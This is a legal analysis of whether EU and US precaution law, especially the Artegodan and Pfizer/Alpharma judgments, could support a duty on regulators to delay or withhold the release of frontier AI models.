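# Can courts infer a duty to delay or withhold frontier AI from a narrow precaution clause? The Artegodan reasoning applied

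## The question and the legal terms it depends on

Under the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, public authorities may, or on some readings must, act against a serious potential harm before science has settled whether the harm is real. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some lawyers now ask whether the principle applies to these models, and in particular whether a court could find in it a duty to delay or withhold a model's release when nobody can confidently say how dangerous it is.

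The question arises because few laws expressly forbid a company from releasing a model whose harms are uncertain. New York briefly had such a prohibition in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. In March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version without the prohibition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must still file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before deploying a model in New York, but the statement covers names, addresses and owners, not safety.

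Other American rules follow a similar pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Trump administration has a voluntary federal framework for evaluating advanced models before public release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether it was truly voluntary. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling it a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the text by then, so the framework is a poor basis for a duty a court could enforce.

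Anyone who wants a duty to delay or withhold frontier AI now has to derive it from older law. They usually start from a legal hook, a provision of limited scope from which a court or advocate derives a wider rule. The model is *Artegodan* (2002), in which an EU court reasoned from a treaty clause on environmental policy to a general principle that also covers public health and safety.

### Weak, strong and middle forms of precaution

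Bourguignon's *The precautionary principle* (2015), an analysis for the European Parliament's research service, traces the principle to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle"), which emerged in the 1970s during work on air pollution law. Precaution deals with hazards that are plausible but whose probabilities are unknown, unlike prevention, which deals with hazards whose effects and probabilities are known.

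The precautionary principle has no agreed definition, but its most widely recognised text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states are to apply a precautionary approach widely, within their capabilities, to protect the environment. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

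Almost every phrase narrows the rule. It protects the environment, not health or safety in general, and it addresses states, not companies. The damage must be serious or irreversible. Either is enough, although some later writers misquote the phrase as "serious and irreversible". The measures must be cost-effective. The second sentence only rules out incomplete science as an excuse for doing nothing, so a state that does nothing because the available measures cost too much does not go against it.

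This is the weak form of precaution, which Garnett and Parsons (2017) sum up in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* as "uncertainty does not justify inaction". It permits regulation before proof is complete, and bans under it are very rare.

The strong form reverses the burden of proof. The standard example is the 1998 Wingspread Statement, drawn up at a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists. It covers threats of harm to human health as well as the environment, drops the requirement that the harm be serious, and requires the proponent of an activity to prove that it is safe. Uncertainty can then be enough to justify a prohibition. Prior authorisation already works similarly for some products, which a maker may sell only after satisfying an authority that they meet set criteria. However, legislation normally creates such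 systems, and the criteria need not require proof that the product is harmless.

Garnett and Parsons label the form between these two "uncertainty justifies action". It requires some showing that a sufficiently serious threat exists. Measures are provisional and open to review, and a ban is the last resort. Garnett and Parsons place the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution in this category.

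But "justifies" can mean either that an authority may act or that it must. A UNESCO commission chose the second meaning in 2005, saying that where harm is morally unacceptable and scientifically plausible, "actions shall be taken to avoid or diminish that harm". The argument about frontier AI needs this mandatory version because the weak form lets a regulator do nothing for other reasons, and the strong form works only if some rule has already placed the burden of proof on the developer.

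**Example – one model under three forms of precaution**

A developer's tests suggest that a new model might help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Outside experts disagree about whether the tests mean much.

Under the weak form, a regulator may restrict the model and cannot justify inaction by the disagreement alone, but it could still decide that a restriction would cost too much. Under the mandatory middle form, the regulator must act in proportion to the threat, though it might only require further tests or a smaller group of first users. Under the strong form, the developer may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe enough.

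### What a general principle of EU law does

A general principle of EU law is an unwritten rule that the EU courts have identified and use to interpret EU acts and judge their validity. According to Tridimas's *The General Principles of Law* (2015), such principles have constitutional status and so rank above ordinary legislation. They include equal treatment and proportionality. Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, to go no further than necessary, and not to impose burdens out of proportion to that aim.

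The courts use general principles in three main ways.

- **Interpreting legislation.** Where an EU act can bear more than one meaning, the courts prefer the meaning that fits the principles. The EU regulation on air passengers gave an express right to compensation for cancelled flights but not for delayed ones. In *Sturgeon* (2009) the Court of Justice relied on equal treatment to extend compensation to long delays.
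- **Testing validity.** The EU courts can annul an EU measure that infringes a general principle. In *Kadi* (2008) the Court of Justice did this to EU sanctions that denied the people on the list effective judicial protection. National courts must also refuse to apply national measures that infringe a general principle, if those measures fall within the scope of EU law.
- **Filling gaps.** In *Mangold* (2005) the Court of Justice treated the ban on age discrimination as a general principle, even though the directive on the subject did not apply to the case.

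Tridimas adds that a breach may also give the injured party a right to claim compensation.

In frontier AI cases, these uses would require a court to do very different things. Interpreting an unclear clause of an AI statute cautiously is ordinary judicial work. A court can annul only an official measure, such as a decision that ignored a known risk. If the legislation contains no duty to withhold models, a court that imposed one would be filling a gap in the law, and would have to decide for itself which models and risks the duty covers and when it ends. The Court of Justice has sometimes refused such tasks.

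### The EU institutions and courts

The European Commission proposes and enforces EU laws, according to Georgetown Law Library's *European Union Research Guide*. The Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the member states, shares the power to adopt and amend those laws with the European Parliament. Each institution needs competence to take a particular measure, meaning authority that the treaties or legislation give it.

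*Artegodan*'s statement about precaution comes from the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. The General Court hears, among other things, cases that companies and individuals bring against EU acts that are addressed to them or affect them directly and individually. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. EUR-Lex's *General Court* notes that the court was called the Court of First Instance until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, so the 2002 *Artegodan* judgment carries the older name.

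### Powers, duties and whom they bind

A power lets an authority act, while a duty makes its failure to act unlawful. The EU courts have used the language of both when discussing precaution. Some judgments hold that authorities may adopt a precautionary measure, and others hold that the precautionary principle requires them to take measures.

Donati (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law*, reconciles the two by separating procedure from substance. In her view, authorities have a duty to take the principle into account. They must examine the scientific assessment carefully and impartially, weigh the advantages and drawbacks of acting, and give reasons for their decision. If they depart from their experts' opinion, they must rely on another opinion of at least the same scientific level. Once they have done this, they remain free to decide whether to adopt a precautionary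 measure. The courts then look only for a manifest error of assessment, a lenient standard under which only obvious and serious mistakes count.

If Donati is right, a regulator responsible for frontier models would act unlawfully if it ignored the evidence about a model, but usually not if it studied the evidence, gave its reasons and allowed the release. Even a duty to adopt some measure would not require the regulator to stop a release, because Bourguignon reports that most experts agree the precautionary principle does not prescribe specific measures such as bans.

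The duty in *Artegodan* falls on "competent authorities", which Bourguignon explains as the EU institutions that prepare and apply legislation, together with member states when they act within the scope of EU law. AI companies are not included. A regulator's duty affects a company only once the regulator uses its powers, and a regulator that lacks the necessary power cannot impose the duty on companies.

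Legislation can bind companies directly, as New York's original prohibition did. A draft that US senators were negotiating in September 2026 combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power for the federal government to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block does not by itself oblige the government to use it.

### How companies release frontier models

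A developer can release a model to more people in steps and stop at any step. Withholding a model means not making it available, or making it available only to selected users, because of its risks. Delaying means withholding it for a time.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What delay or withholding would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Limiting use inside the company until testing is complete |
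| Selected users | Testers, partners or customers whom the developer chooses | Keeping the group small, or not opening it |
| General access | Anyone who signs up, while the model stays on servers the developer controls | Postponing the launch, or keeping the model with selected users |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Offering the model as a service and keeping the weights private |

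A developer can tighten safeguards or close access at any of the first three stages, although it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Once it releases the weights, it cannot recall copies that other people have made. The case for precaution is therefore strongest before that release, because later evidence of danger would come too late to reverse it.

The stages a legal duty covers depend on its wording. California's frontier AI statute, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. The *Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, starts from the same idea. A ban on deployment in this sense would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however risky that use might be, but it would appear to cover a release to a few chosen customers.

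New York's amended Act addresses internal use through disclosure. Large developers must describe how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They must also send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Three questions for every case

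Judgments, statutes and treaties on precaution differ on three points that each affect whether they could support a duty to delay or withhold a frontier model.

1. **Does precaution permit action or require it?** If it requires action, it also matters whether an authority can comply by considering the evidence, or must adopt a measure.
2. **Whom does it bind?** The answer may be a legislature, a regulator, a national government or the company itself.
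3. **How much evidence of harm does it need?** Small changes of wording can move this threshold a long way. In 1987 the governments around the North Sea accepted that they might have to control dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. Three years later they undertook to act against certain persistent and toxic substances even where "no scientific evidence" proved such a link.

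## Artegodan: from an environmental clause to a general principle

The Court of First Instance's *Artegodan v Commission* (2002) concerned slimming drugs that contained amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, such as amfepramone and phentermine. Doctors in several member states had prescribed them for obesity for many years. National authorities had issued the marketing authorisations that companies needed to sell the drugs.

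In May 1995 Germany referred the drugs to the EU's expert committee on medicines, the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products. The German regulator suspected that they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and often fatal form of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

In July 1996 the committee accepted that a study had proved the link. It also found that patients lost only 2 to 5 kg on average in short-term treatment and regained weight as soon as they stopped. Nobody had established that the drugs worked in the long term. The committee still considered the benefits greater than the risks, provided doctors used the drugs more narrowly.

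The Commission followed this advice. Its decision of 9 December 1996 kept the drugs on the market with new prescribing instructions. Doctors were to give them only to patients with a body mass index of at least 30 who had not responded to a weight-reducing regimen alone, and for no longer than three months.

### The withdrawal decisions of March 2000

In November 1997 Belgium reported heart valve disorders in patients who had taken another slimming drug, fenfluramine, sometimes together with phentermine and amfepramone. The committee reopened its assessment but did not conclude that the drugs were more dangerous than it had thought. On some points the evidence of danger had weakened. Later data had cast doubt on the study of lung disease, and the committee now said it could neither support nor refute an increased risk from amfepramone.

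The committee had changed its test of whether the drugs worked. It now regarded obesity as a chronic disorder, so an effective drug had to produce significant weight loss for at least a year. Drugs that patients could take for only three months did not meet this test. On 31 August 1999 the committee recommended withdrawing them. Four members dissented, preferring a suspension because they wanted long-term trials. The companies had offered to run new trials.

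On 9 March 2000 the Commission adopted three decisions ordering the member states to withdraw the authorisations within 30 days. Artegodan, a German company that sold a drug containing amfepramone, challenged the decision on that substance. Other manufacturers brought seven similar cases, and the court heard all eight together.

The court therefore considered precaution in deciding how much an authority must prove before it takes an approved medicine off the market. The companies wanted the court to annul decisions the regulator had already made, so nobody was asking it to force a reluctant regulator to act.

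### The derivation, step by step

The court explained where the precautionary principle comes from before it dealt with the evidence. It defined the principle in paragraph 184 of the official numbering, which later judgments use. The definition is paragraph 185 in the copy on BAILII, a free legal database, because the numbering there is one too high from paragraph 26 onwards.

The reasoning in paragraphs 182 to 184 has six steps.

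1. Article 174(2) of the EC Treaty expressly included the precautionary principle in environmental policy and made it binding there.
2. Article 174(1) listed the protection of human health among the objectives of environmental policy.
3. The Treaty called for a high level of protection for health in Article 3(p), for consumers in Article 153 and for the environment in Article 174(2).
4. Articles 6 and 152(1) made the protection of the environment and of human health part of all Community policies.
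5. The purpose of precaution is to ensure this high level of protection in everything the Community does.
6. Precaution is therefore a general principle of Community law. Under it, the authorities responsible must act suitably against "specific potential risks" to people's health, to safety or to the environment, and must put those interests before economic ones.

The court stated the fifth step first and then cited the treaty articles to support it. In 2009 the Lisbon Treaty renamed the EC Treaty the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) and renumbered its articles.

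| EC Treaty article | TFEU article today | What it adds to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 174(1) and (2) | 191(1) and (2) | Names precaution, and makes health an aim of environmental policy |
| 3(p) | No single successor; 6(a) and 9 are the closest | Lists a high level of health protection among the Community's activities |
| 6 | 11 | Brings environmental protection into all policies |
| 152(1) | 168(1) | Brings a high level of health protection into all policies |
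| 153 | 169 and 12 | Calls for a high level of consumer protection |

The TFEU still mentions precaution only in its article on environmental policy, so the starting point of the argument is the same today.

### Does the argument hold?

The first two steps stay close to the text, but they do not extend precaution beyond environmental policy. Environmental policy covers lung damage from polluted air but not from a slimming pill, so its aim of protecting health cannot by itself bring precaution into the law on medicines.

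The third step concerns how much protection the Treaty calls for, while precaution concerns what an authority should do when it does not know whether a danger is real. An authority could pursue a high level of protection by acting firmly against proven dangers alone. An opponent could add that the Treaty includes precaution in the article on the environment but not in the articles on health and consumers, which looks deliberate. The court acknowledged that the Treaty mentions precaution only once, but it did not explain why the omission elsewhere should not count.

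The fourth step extends the argument beyond environmental policy, and it works better for some interests than for others. Article 6 required the Community to integrate environmental protection requirements into its other policies. If precaution is one of those requirements, the Community had to apply it in those policies too.

Article 152(1) extended only the high level of protection for health, so precaution follows only if the fifth step is also right. The court cited no equivalent provision for consumers, although Article 153(2) required other policies to take consumer protection into account.

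The court also changes its wording without explanation, from "consumer safety" in paragraph 183 to "safety" in the definition in paragraph 184. This could matter for frontier AI, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid threatens safety in the broad sense, but not obviously the safety of consumers. The wording matters less for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, which threatens public health on any reading.

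The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which none of the articles states. That step is a claim about the purpose of precaution. If precaution is a way to achieve a high level of protection, and a treaty requires such protection in every area, then precaution is useful in every area.

The court did have some support for this claim. It cited an earlier Court of Justice judgment on the export ban on British beef during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis. That judgment had already allowed precautionary measures where risks to human health were uncertain.

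The political institutions had also moved in this direction. In 2000 the European Commission noted in a press release that the Treaty did not define precaution and prescribed it only once. The Commission nevertheless set out guidelines for applying the principle and sought a common approach to risks that science could not yet fully evaluate. The Council of the European Union endorsed the broad lines of this approach and considered that the principle applied to "the policies and action of the Community and its Member States", without limiting it to the environment.

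Article 174(2) supplied the precautionary principle, but only for environmental policy. The court therefore needed Articles 6 and 152(1) to extend it to slimming drugs. This limits the use of *Artegodan* as a model elsewhere, because anyone who wants to widen a narrow precaution clause in another treaty or statute needs to find provisions that similarly extend its scope.

If the court was right, the principle already covers potential risks to health and safety in every field in which the EU acts, including the regulation of technology, so nobody has to repeat the derivation for AI within the EU. It is harder to say what the principle obliges an authority to do.

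### "Requiring", "may" and the authority's discretion

In paragraph 184, the court describes a principle "requiring" authorities to act. The next paragraph is more permissive. There the court repeats, as settled case-law, that where the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions "may take precautionary measures" without waiting for the danger to become fully apparent.

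Under paragraph 186, if scientists cannot establish with sufficient certainty whether a risk exists, the decision to rely on precaution depends "as a general rule" on the level of protection the authority has chosen. The authority must give health, safety and the environment priority over economic interests, and must respect proportionality and non-discrimination. Within those limits, one authority could tolerate an uncertain risk that another would not.

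In paragraph 192 the language becomes mandatory again, and much more specific. The precautionary principle "requires the suspension or withdrawal" of a marketing authorisation if new data raise serious doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy and those doubts lead to the conclusion that its risks outweigh its benefits.

In its press release, the Court of First Instance described this more briefly as a duty to suspend or withdraw where there are serious doubts. That sentence omits the condition about risks and benefits, so anyone relying on it alone would think the duty is broader than it is.

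The best way to reconcile these paragraphs is to look at the legislation behind them. Article 11 of Directive 65/65, the EU's basic law on medicines at the time, provided that authorities "shall suspend or revoke" an authorisation where a medicine proved harmful in normal use, lacked therapeutic efficacy or did not have the declared composition. The legislature had already chosen the conditions for acting and the consequence. When the science was unsettled, precaution affected how an authority should decide whether those conditions were met.

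The General Court's *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010), a later judgment in a claim for damages, supports this reading. The court said that the Commission had wide discretion when it made complex assessments under scientific uncertainty. But the Commission had to suspend or withdraw the authorisation once one of the conditions in Article 11 was satisfied, and had to leave it in place if it could not prove any of them.

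In Donati's view, precaution mainly imposes a duty to examine the evidence properly. That fits paragraph 186 well but fits paragraph 192 less well, since the latter requires the authority to remove the product. An AI regulator would have a similar duty only if its own legislation required it to stop or withdraw a model in defined circumstances. If the legislation provided that the regulator "may" restrict a model, paragraphs 185 and 186 would be the closer comparison, and a decision not to restrict it would be much harder to challenge.

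### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof in *Artegodan* changed when a medicine received its authorisation.

Before authorisation, the company had to prove, mainly through clinical trials, that the medicine worked and was safe. The authority had to refuse an application that did not sufficiently substantiate the medicine's efficacy. In exceptional circumstances, for example if the state of science made complete information impossible, it could approve a medicine on condition that the company carried out further studies.

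An authorisation lasted five years. During that time the law presumed that the medicine's benefits outweighed its risks, so the company did not have to keep proving it. An authority that wanted to withdraw the authorisation had to prove that one of the conditions in Article 11 was met, and the Commission accepted that it bore this burden.

Precaution lightened the authority's burden of proof without shifting it to the company. The authority had to produce "solid and convincing evidence" that could reasonably raise doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy, but it did not have to settle the scientific question. The court expressly rejected the companies' argument that this reversed the burden of proof. Two months earlier, in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, the same court had addressed the separate issue of what makes a risk serious enough to consider.

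When the five years ended, the authority reassessed the medicine using reports of side effects and other monitoring data. It could also suspend a medicine at any time in an emergency.

For withdrawals during the five years, the court also normally required new, objective scientific or medical data showing a new potential risk or a lack of efficacy. The authority could act without new data only if it acknowledged in detail that its earlier assessment had been wrong. The court reasoned that the company had already proved its case, and that removing a medicine without solid evidence would leave doctors with fewer treatments to choose from.

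These rules support the case for withholding AI models less than they first appear to. The companies had to prove safety before sale because the directives on medicines required it, not because the court derived that burden from precaution. A developer that may lawfully release a model without approval is closer to the holder of an existing authorisation, because the regulator has to make the case against the product. Even this comparison is too favourable to the developer, since the presumption in favour of an authorised medicine depended on an earlier examination that an unreviewed model has not passed.

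### Why the companies won

The court annulled the Commission's decisions as far as they concerned the companies' medicines. Its first reason was that the Commission did not have competence to order the withdrawals, regardless of how dangerous or effective the drugs were.

The Commission had relied on Article 15a of Directive 75/319, which allowed it to take binding decisions on authorisations that member states had granted under a particular chapter of the directive. That chapter dealt mainly with the mutual recognition of national approvals. The authorisations for the slimming drugs were purely national in origin, but the Commission argued that its 1996 decision had harmonised them and so brought them within its powers. The court disagreed, because the 1996 procedure was only consultative and the Community could act only within the powers that the Treaty and legislation gave it. The power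 to withdraw the drugs still belonged to the member states.

The judgment that described precaution as a duty on "competent authorities" also annulled a protective measure because the authority that adopted it lacked the competence to do so. The principle guides how an authority uses its existing powers but does not give it new ones, however serious the suspected harm.

**Example – a regulator with and without the necessary power**

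An AI company has released a model to the public. An independent laboratory then publishes tests suggesting that the model could help someone with little training make a toxin. Other experts question the tests.

Suppose a statute says the national regulator "shall suspend" a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. On the reasoning in *Artegodan*, the regulator would have to suspend the model, even if experts disagreed, if the tests were solid enough to raise serious doubts and those doubts tipped the balance against it.

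Suppose the statute lets the regulator only request documents and publish warnings. Precaution might affect how the regulator uses those two powers, but it would not allow the regulator to suspend the model. A court would annul a suspension for lack of competence.

The court then gave a second reason, in case it was wrong about competence. The Commission had confirmed that the data on the drugs' effects were identical in 1996 and 1999, and the committee had not found that the risks had changed. The only new element was a claimed consensus among doctors that obesity drugs should work in the long term. The court held that a change in a scientific criterion could not justify a withdrawal without new data to support it (paragraph 211). It also found that the medical guidelines the Commission relied on did not set out the new criterion. The withdrawals therefore infringed Article 11 (paragraph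 220).

### The appeal in 2003

The Commission appealed on both points. On competence, it argued, among other things, that the directive made the Community responsible for protecting public health whenever certain situations required it.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003). The judges focused on the wording of Article 15a. The 1996 decision had amended only part of the information that accompanied each authorisation, which could not turn a national authorisation into one granted under the directive's own procedures.

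In paragraph 52, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on competence alone, "without it being necessary to rule on the other pleas". It therefore did not review what the lower court had said about Article 11, new data or precaution. Lawyers sometimes describe the 2002 judgment as upheld on appeal, which is true only of the result and the finding on competence. The Court of Justice did not approve the definition in paragraph 184.

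### The claim for damages

Artegodan's drug, Tenuate Retard, had been off the German market since March 2002. The company began selling it again in November 2003, after the German authorities cancelled their own withdrawal. It then asked the Commission for about €1.65 million in compensation. When the Commission refused, Artegodan sued for a slightly smaller sum.

To succeed, Artegodan had to show a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule intended to give rights to individuals. The second reason for the 2002 judgment, that the Commission had infringed Article 11, therefore became important again. If that finding was final, Artegodan had already established one breach and needed only to show that it was serious enough.

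The General Court held in 2010 that the finding was final, because the appeal against the 2002 judgment had failed. It still rejected the claim because it considered the infringement excusable, given the imprecise wording of Article 11, the lack of any similar precedent and the priority of public health.

Artegodan appealed, and the Commission cross-appealed on the question of finality. Advocate General Bot agreed with the Commission in his independent, non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice, *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (Bot, 2011). He reasoned that once a party has appealed, only the points the higher court expressly upholds become final. The Court of Justice had expressly declined to examine the infringement of Article 11, so that question was still open.

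In *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice reached the same conclusion. A judgment is final only on matters that the court "actually or necessarily settled", and after the 2003 appeal the annulment rested only on the lack of competence. The General Court had made an error of law by treating the infringement of Article 11 as established.

The Court of Justice then examined Article 11 itself and disagreed with the 2002 judgment. It held that nothing in the article prevented an authority from using long-term efficacy as its test. A withdrawal had to rest on "concrete and objective factors", but a new consensus among medical experts could qualify, just as new scientific data could. The court found that such a consensus had emerged from 1997 onwards, in the committee's guidelines and a series of expert reports. The Commission had therefore complied with Article 11,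 and Artegodan lost.

This means the law as stated in *Artegodan* no longer strictly requires new data. Bot had explained that a strict requirement would be unwise because years of experience with a medicine can reveal as much about it as a new trial, and because an authority should be able to respond when specialists reach a shared view. Bot still required specific evidence amounting to "more than mere doubts".

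If experts came to regard an old method of safety testing as inadequate, an AI regulator could similarly argue that it might reassess a model without running a new experiment on it. The analogy is limited because the 2012 ruling concerned whether a medicine worked, not a suspected new danger. The ruling also required a real consensus, which is often missing in debates about frontier AI risks.

Precaution played a smaller part in the later proceedings than in 2002. Bot mentioned it as a reason to give the authority more room for judgment, which is almost the opposite of using it to compel a decision. The Court of Justice did not mention it in its findings and relied instead on the principle that public health takes precedence over economic considerations.

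### How much authority does the passage have?

Paragraph 184 is weak as a statement in this litigation because the case was not decided on it. It forms part of the judgment's second reason, which never became final and whose central point the Court of Justice later rejected. Even there, the definition did little to decide the outcome. The companies won on Article 11 because there were no new data, and the court took the requirement for new data largely from the directives' references to scientific progress and new discoveries.

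The 2012 ruling settled which findings the parties could no longer dispute. Other courts could still adopt the Artegodan reasoning, and the General Court has done so repeatedly.

The court that decided *Artegodan* repeated its definition of the precautionary principle in *Solvay Pharmaceuticals v Council* (2003), a case about an additive in animal feed, and in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), on restrictions on pesticides that may harm bees. In *France v Commission* (2011), on controls against brain diseases in sheep and goats, it traced the principle to the same group of treaty articles as in *Artegodan*. The Court of Justice has separately accepted, for example in *Blaise* (2019), that precaution applies outside environmental policy.

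In the 2010 damages case, the General Court reused what the 2002 judgment had said about evidence and discretion, but not its definition of the precautionary principle.

Academics also generally accept the broad scope. Janssen and van Asselt describe precaution as a general principle of EU law. In *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, de Sadeleer writes that it has an "uncontested position" in Community law, though he finds its outlines "far from clear". Garnett and Parsons report that the principle has spread from the environment to public health and consumer safety.

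The judgments that adopted the 2002 definition added a qualification that the result of the 2002 case had only implied. From *Solvay* onwards, the General Court has said that the principle requires authorities to take appropriate measures when they exercise the powers that the relevant rules give them. A claimant who wanted a court to make a regulator withhold a frontier model could therefore cite a long line of cases to show that the principle exists, but would still have to identify the rule that gives the regulator power to withhold the model.

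## Pfizer and Alpharma: how much evidence precaution requires and how costs count

On 11 September 2002, about two months before *Artegodan*, the Court of First Instance set out how much scientific evidence an authority needs before taking a precautionary measure. Two drug companies had challenged an EU ban on antibiotics in animal feed, in *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002) and *Alpharma Inc. v. Council of the European Union* (2002). The court upheld the ban in both cases.

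### The 1998 ban

For many years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed so that the animals grew faster and ate less. Since the 1970s many scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to the drugs and that this resistance could spread to people, particularly through food. Doctors might then be unable to treat some dangerous infections.

On 17 December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives: virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate. It left four others on the market. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma was Europe's only producer of bacitracin zinc, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

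Farmers had used the antibiotic virginiamycin in animals for more than thirty years, but doctors did not use it. Its use on farms raised concern because bacteria that became resistant to it could also resist two related human medicines, pristinamycin and Synercid, which hospitals might need when other antibiotics failed. Both sides in *Pfizer* accepted that nobody had yet proved that such resistance passed from animals to people.

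Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998. Its veterinary laboratory reported that bacteria from animals and bacteria from hospital patients in France carried the same resistance gene. The laboratory also acknowledged that Denmark faced no serious public health risk at the time, because Danish doctors did not use this family of antibiotics.

The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion, and the committee replied in July 1998 that Denmark had produced no new evidence of transfer and that the data did not justify the ban. It shared the general concern about resistance genes in livestock, but said that nobody could assess the risk fully without measuring how much resistance passed to people. It was firmly convinced that no harm would occur during that work, and expected monitoring to reveal any significant rise in resistance. A few days later Denmark presented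 a new experiment on live rats, which the committee said added nothing.

The Council banned virginiamycin anyway. It also banned bacitracin zinc without an opinion from the committee and without waiting for a wider report on antibiotic resistance due in mid-1999.

In June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he could not rule out an increase in resistance in human medicine, and he considered that such an increase would have very serious consequences.

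### How much evidence is enough

The ban belonged to agricultural policy, so the court first had to explain why precaution applied. It relied on some of the treaty articles it later used in *Artegodan*, and Alpharma did not dispute the point.

The court then set a lower and an upper limit on the evidence that an authority needs.

- **More than conjecture.** An authority may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that nobody has verified scientifically.
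- **Less than proof.** An authority does not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or how serious the harm would be, and does not have to wait for the harm to occur.

Between these limits, an authority may act if the risk appears "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The court described risk as depending on the probability of harm, so conceivable harm alone does not meet the test. It also ruled out aiming for "zero risk", because nobody can prove scientifically that an additive carries no present or future risk.

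The court did not say how probable the harm has to be. Its treatment of bacitracin zinc gives the best indication of what "adequately" means, because the evidence on that drug was thin. Very few researchers had studied whether resistance to it could pass from animals to people, and scientists were sharply divided on whether feeding it to animals increased resistance. The court noted that the Council had stated its conclusion on the second question more positively than the evidence allowed.

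The Council had a large body of research on how resistance to other antibiotics spreads. Its experts argued that resistance to bacitracin zinc probably spread by a similar mechanism. Alpharma's experts replied that each antibiotic was different and that only experiments on the product itself could give reliable answers. However, one of them, Professor Olsvik, accepted under questioning that a public authority assessing risk could reasonably rely on research into other antibiotics, and the court agreed.

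An authority may therefore meet the test without direct evidence about the product if it has good evidence about similar products and a scientific reason to think the product works the same way.

### What scientists decide and what authorities decide

The court separated two tasks. In the scientific risk assessment, experts identify and describe the hazard, estimate how far people are exposed to it and characterise the resulting risk. The public authority decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society and which measure to take. The press release calls this political part "risk management".

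An authority setting the acceptable level of risk may consider how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it would be reversible and whether it might appear late. A small probability of very serious harm can therefore be unacceptable even if the same probability of minor harm would be acceptable.

An authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as circumstances allow from competent, independent advisers who work transparently. If the data do not permit a full assessment, the authority must choose between waiting for more research and acting on what it has.

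The authority may also disagree with its advisers. The court explained in *Pfizer* that the committee's members had no democratic mandate and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". This judgment is also the source of the rule Donati describes, that an authority that departs from an expert opinion needs reasons of at least the same scientific level. The Council met this requirement partly by using material from the committee's own opinion.

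Acting without an opinion from the competent committee is harder to justify. Segnana's (2002) case note on the two judgments points out that the court allowed this only in exceptional circumstances. A group of national officials could not replace the scientists, because it was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The court nevertheless found exceptional circumstances in both cases, so the exception may be wider in practice than it sounds.

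An AI regulator that followed these rules could restrict a model that its technical advisers thought acceptable. It might find it harder to allow a model they had warned against. In *Pfizer* the court said that the institutions could depart from the advice only for reasons of health protection, so a regulator that overrode a safety warning to help its domestic industry would be in a weak position.

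Neither judgment required the Council to ban anything. The court said that the institutions "may" take protective measures and left them to decide whether to wait. Paragraph 355 of *Alpharma* goes a little further, describing precaution as a principle under which an authority "may be required to take action" before harm becomes apparent. But the court wrote this while upholding a ban that the Council had chosen to adopt, and it did not say when an authority would be required to act.

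### The Commission's conditions for precautionary measures

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lists six conditions for precautionary measures. It appeared more than a year after the ban, so the court did not hold the Council to it. But the court accepted that parts of the Communication reflected the law as it already stood in 1998, and the court's own reasoning follows the Communication closely.

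The court did not work through the six conditions one by one, but the antibiotics cases contain something similar to each of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest parallel in the antibiotics cases |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | A measure that fits the chosen level of protection, after considering less restrictive options | The court considered tighter controls on sales and a gradual phase-out |
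| Non-discrimination | Similar treatment of comparable situations | The Council applied one policy to antibiotics used on both animals and people |
| Consistency | Measures similar to those already taken in comparable areas | The Commission had earlier withdrawn avoparcin, another growth promoter, as a precaution |
| Costs and benefits | A comparison of acting and not acting, in the short and long term | Dutch and Swedish reports examined the effects of a ban |
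| Review | Re-examination as scientific knowledge develops | The Council had to re-examine the ban |
| Responsibility for evidence | A decision on who must produce the missing data | The Commission, member states and drug companies were already running a research programme |

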